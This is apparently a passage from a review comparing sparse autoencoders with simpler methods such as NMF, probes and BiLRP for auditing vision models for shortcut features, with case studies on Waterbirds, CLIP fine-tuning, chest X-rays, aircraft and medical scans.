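The evidence against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes mainly from language models. In one study of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on the original activations. In another study, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting concepts, and prompting and fine-tuning beat it at steering the model. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. In both studies, the researchers knew in advance which concepts they were looking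 for.

Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by noting that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This can't fully explain them, because a representation with less information may still be easier to extract information from, as a network's later layers are. But the 113-task study also tested scarce data and noisy labels, where an easier representation should help most, and the SAE still didn't perform best.

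Their main example of discovery is about news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing headlines, selected the latents that best predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or running the same procedure without the SAE.

The strongest part of the argument is that an inaccurate latent can still be useful. A "grass" latent that misses a third of all grass is a poor grass detector, but it can prompt an auditor to consider grass. The auditor can then label the photographs directly and stop using the latent.

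This works only for concepts that the SAE finds. Checking a lead can show that it is false, but it won't reveal a shortcut that has no latent in the SAE's dictionary, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no shortcuts. Peng and colleagues discuss two other objections. One is that the most important problems involve known concepts, and the other is that their division is too sharp, since some newer SAE methods also do well with known concepts.

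Choosing a method is also difficult because the argument applies to any method that lists concepts without labels, including NMF and clustering, which are simpler.

### Finding a background with NMF

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) applies NMF to a real version of the cow problem, using Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, the background is random. The method needs the correct species group for each audit image, but nobody has to label the backgrounds or suspect that they matter.

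For each class, Vitry and colleagues factorised the activations of image crops into ten concepts, much as CRAFT does. They then used the classifier's mistakes to find suspicious concepts:

1. Take an image that the classifier got wrong.
2. Move its activation a step in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely.
3. Record which concepts switch on or off.
4. For each concept, average two net rates: how often it switches on in missed members of the class, and how often it switches off in images wrongly assigned to the class.

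In the cow example, correcting a missed cow on a beach would tend to add grass, and correcting a horse mistaken for a cow would tend to remove it. If the corrections switched grass on for 70% of the missed cows and off for 60% of the false ones, and never did the reverse, grass would score 0.65. Horns should change less consistently, because a missed cow usually has visible horns already. Vitry and colleagues treat a score above 0.55 as suspicious.

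On Waterbirds, the suspicious concepts were mostly backgrounds, such as vegetation for landbirds and sea for waterbirds. Removing them raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. The researchers chose the 0.55 threshold after comparing scores with known background masks, so the audit was not completely blind.

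For hair colour in celebrity photographs, where the known shortcut is gender, accuracy in the worst group rose from 43.4% to 53.8% with the same settings. The random control averaged 45.4% with a standard error of 17.9 points, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on choosing the right concepts. The suspicious concepts seemed to show the shape and length of hair and matched gender only weakly. Gender affects many parts of a face, which may be why a method based on small crops didn't find it as one concept.

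Joseph and colleagues also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by editing SAE latents in CLIP. The networks and selection rules differ, so the results don't establish which method is better, but NMF's success shows that an auditor can find this shortcut without an SAE.

Auditing a model may not require a dictionary. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares how strongly CLIP associates words with different groups of images. On Waterbirds, the words with the clearest contrasts included "sea", "ocean" and "forest". A language model that summarised captions gave noisier suggestions, such as pirate-themed settings.

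Both approaches work best when the audit images include cases where the shortcut fails. *Peel, Don't Whack* tested one collection in which the available images had the same backgrounds as the training images, and the classifier made at most five errors per class. An auditor with only images of cows on grass would also have few cases where the shortcut fails.

### Does the SAE beat a simpler method?

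Direct comparisons of methods on vision tasks are more informative than separate reports of each method's success. In tests by Klotz and colleagues, supervised probes clearly beat SAE latents on concepts that people had already labelled. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with simpler methods on a practical task.

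Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it better at ImageNet but can make it worse on unusual images, such as paintings and cartoons. Morelli and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty based on an SAE trained on the original CLIP. It penalises latents that become active on images where they were inactive before fine-tuning, and changes that the SAE's atoms can't describe. The simpler alternatives penalise any change in CLIP's final image vector, or restrict changes to a fixed set of PCA directions.

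| Restriction during fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on four altered test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| L1 penalty on changes | 82.8 | 64.3 |
| L2 penalty on changes | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| PCA directions | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| SAE latents | 82.9 | 64.6 |

Almost all the benefit comes from limiting change in some way. The SAE's lead of 0.1 points over L2 and PCA is no larger than the variation between its own three training runs, and Morelli and colleagues call the gain over direct penalties marginal. The SAE's lead was larger on wildlife photographs from new locations, with an F1 score of 38.1 against 34.7 for L2, although its runs varied by 1.6. On satellite images, the SAE and L2 tied at 42.8. Neither of these last two comparisons included PCA.

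The SAE also helped audit what fine-tuning had changed. Without a penalty, only 19% of the latents active in the original model remained active. But the old SAE reconstructed the fine-tuned activations so badly that its error exceeded their variance, so a missing latent may not mean a missing concept. The adaptation method that Lim and colleagues studied, by contrast, left CLIP's weights alone and hardly changed its prominent latents. CKA between the original and fine-tuned models fell to 0.40, which shows a large change without requiring an SAE. However, the SAE also suggests which concepts changed. For instance, in a photograph that CLIP had misclassified, a "pirate ship" latent overtook a "schooner" latent.

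Different methods also suited different tasks in a model of neutrino-detector data. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE latent passed the study's tests for that task. The SAE did separate two properties that PCA combined in a single component.

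### X-rays, logos and faulty products

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the clearest audits of general vision models. The researchers looked for models that succeed for the wrong reasons, without using an SAE or a list of concepts. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work.

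BiLRP explains why a model gives two images similar vectors by dividing the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image. Kauffmann and colleagues applied it to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. They had used the model's activations to train a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which reached 88.6% accuracy when both classes counted equally. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, BiLRP traced much of the similarity to text printed on the images.

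The X-rays came from two collections, and every positive case came from the smaller one, where 62% of the training images were positive. Anything that identified the collection was therefore a useful clue. On the smaller collection, the classifier wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative test images, although that is only ten of 25. Comparing accuracy by collection would have exposed the problem more simply, as Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge, but only for someone who knew where each image came from. The comparison also wouldn't have pointed to the text.

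The evidence about ordinary CLIP is stronger because the researchers changed one thing at a time. BiLRP suggested that CLIP matched garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photographs. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every truck picture, CLIP's accuracy at distinguishing eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%. Goh's experiment with an apple labelled "iPod" and Joseph's edits of text latents independently support the finding that text can mislead CLIP, though those results don't cover the X-ray classifier.

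The audit also found that PatchCore, which looks for faulty products using activations from a trained network, relied partly on very fine pixel detail, a cue that few people would put on a list of concepts. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when the researchers switched to a smoother way of shrinking the photographs. Blurring the input before analysis raised the score to 0.96. Testing several resizing methods would have revealed the weakness without any explanation method, if someone had thought to try it.

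Removing channels repairs one network, but another network trained on the same images may learn the shortcut again. Schnake and colleagues therefore tried cleaning the images. They added watermarks to every handwritten 6 in a training set, described the images with a learned dictionary of strokes, and removed the strokes that overlapped the watermark. Networks retrained on the cleaned images came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained without watermarks. The researchers told the method where the watermark was, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can find a shortcut by itself.

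### SAEs on aircraft and medical scans

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* examines a convolutional network that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The sparse autoencoder had latents for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, though most also responded to neighbouring parts. For eight hand-picked latents, blurring the area around the strongest activation changed 22.0% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for random areas of the same image, while setting a latent to zero everywhere changed no predictions.

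The two results are compatible because blurring an area removes everything in it, including information that other latents carry. They show that the latents marked important areas, but not that the network depended on any single latent. An ordinary heat map might have found the same areas, but the study didn't compare the SAE with one. The study was also a poor test for shortcuts, since all eight latents represented parts of aircraft. An auditor would have looked for latents that represented something else, such as runways or airline logos. The study used one SAE and relied on manual inspection of its latents.

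In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, with 909,873 CT and MRI slices. They trained SAEs on activations from DINOv3 and from BiomedParse, a model built for medical images. The latents captured the type of scan, the angle of the slice, the body part and some facts about the patient.

With only ten SAE latents, anatomy classifiers kept 87.8% of the AUC they reached with BiomedParse's full activations, and 82.4% with DINOv3's. These percentages overstate the latents' performance, because guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and would keep about 55%. Counting only the AUC above 0.5, ten latents kept roughly 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3. SAEs trained on an untrained copy of BiomedParse reached an R² as high as 0.915 but an AUC of at most 0.65, so most of the anatomical information came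 from BiomedParse's training.

No doctor checked the names of the latents. A language model that can read images described each of the 100 clearest latents in each vision model, and a separate run of the same language model then tried to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of DINOv3's latents and 70 of BiomedParse's. Random guessing would average 20 correct. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen latents and might concern another part of the body. The second run saw the same images as the first, so the test doesn't show whether the descriptions fit new images.

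Each image came with 138 pieces of information, including the anatomy and scanning settings, so linear probes could have tested for many of these concepts directly. Wesp and colleagues didn't compare their SAEs with PCA or NMF, so it is unclear whether a simpler factorisation would have found the same concepts.

They also didn't find a flaw in a diagnostic model, because the collection excludes images of disease. Their latents for scan type and patient characteristics would be obvious things to check when auditing one. A hospital could train a diagnostic classifier on the same activations, edit those latents, and see whether the classifier's diagnoses changed.
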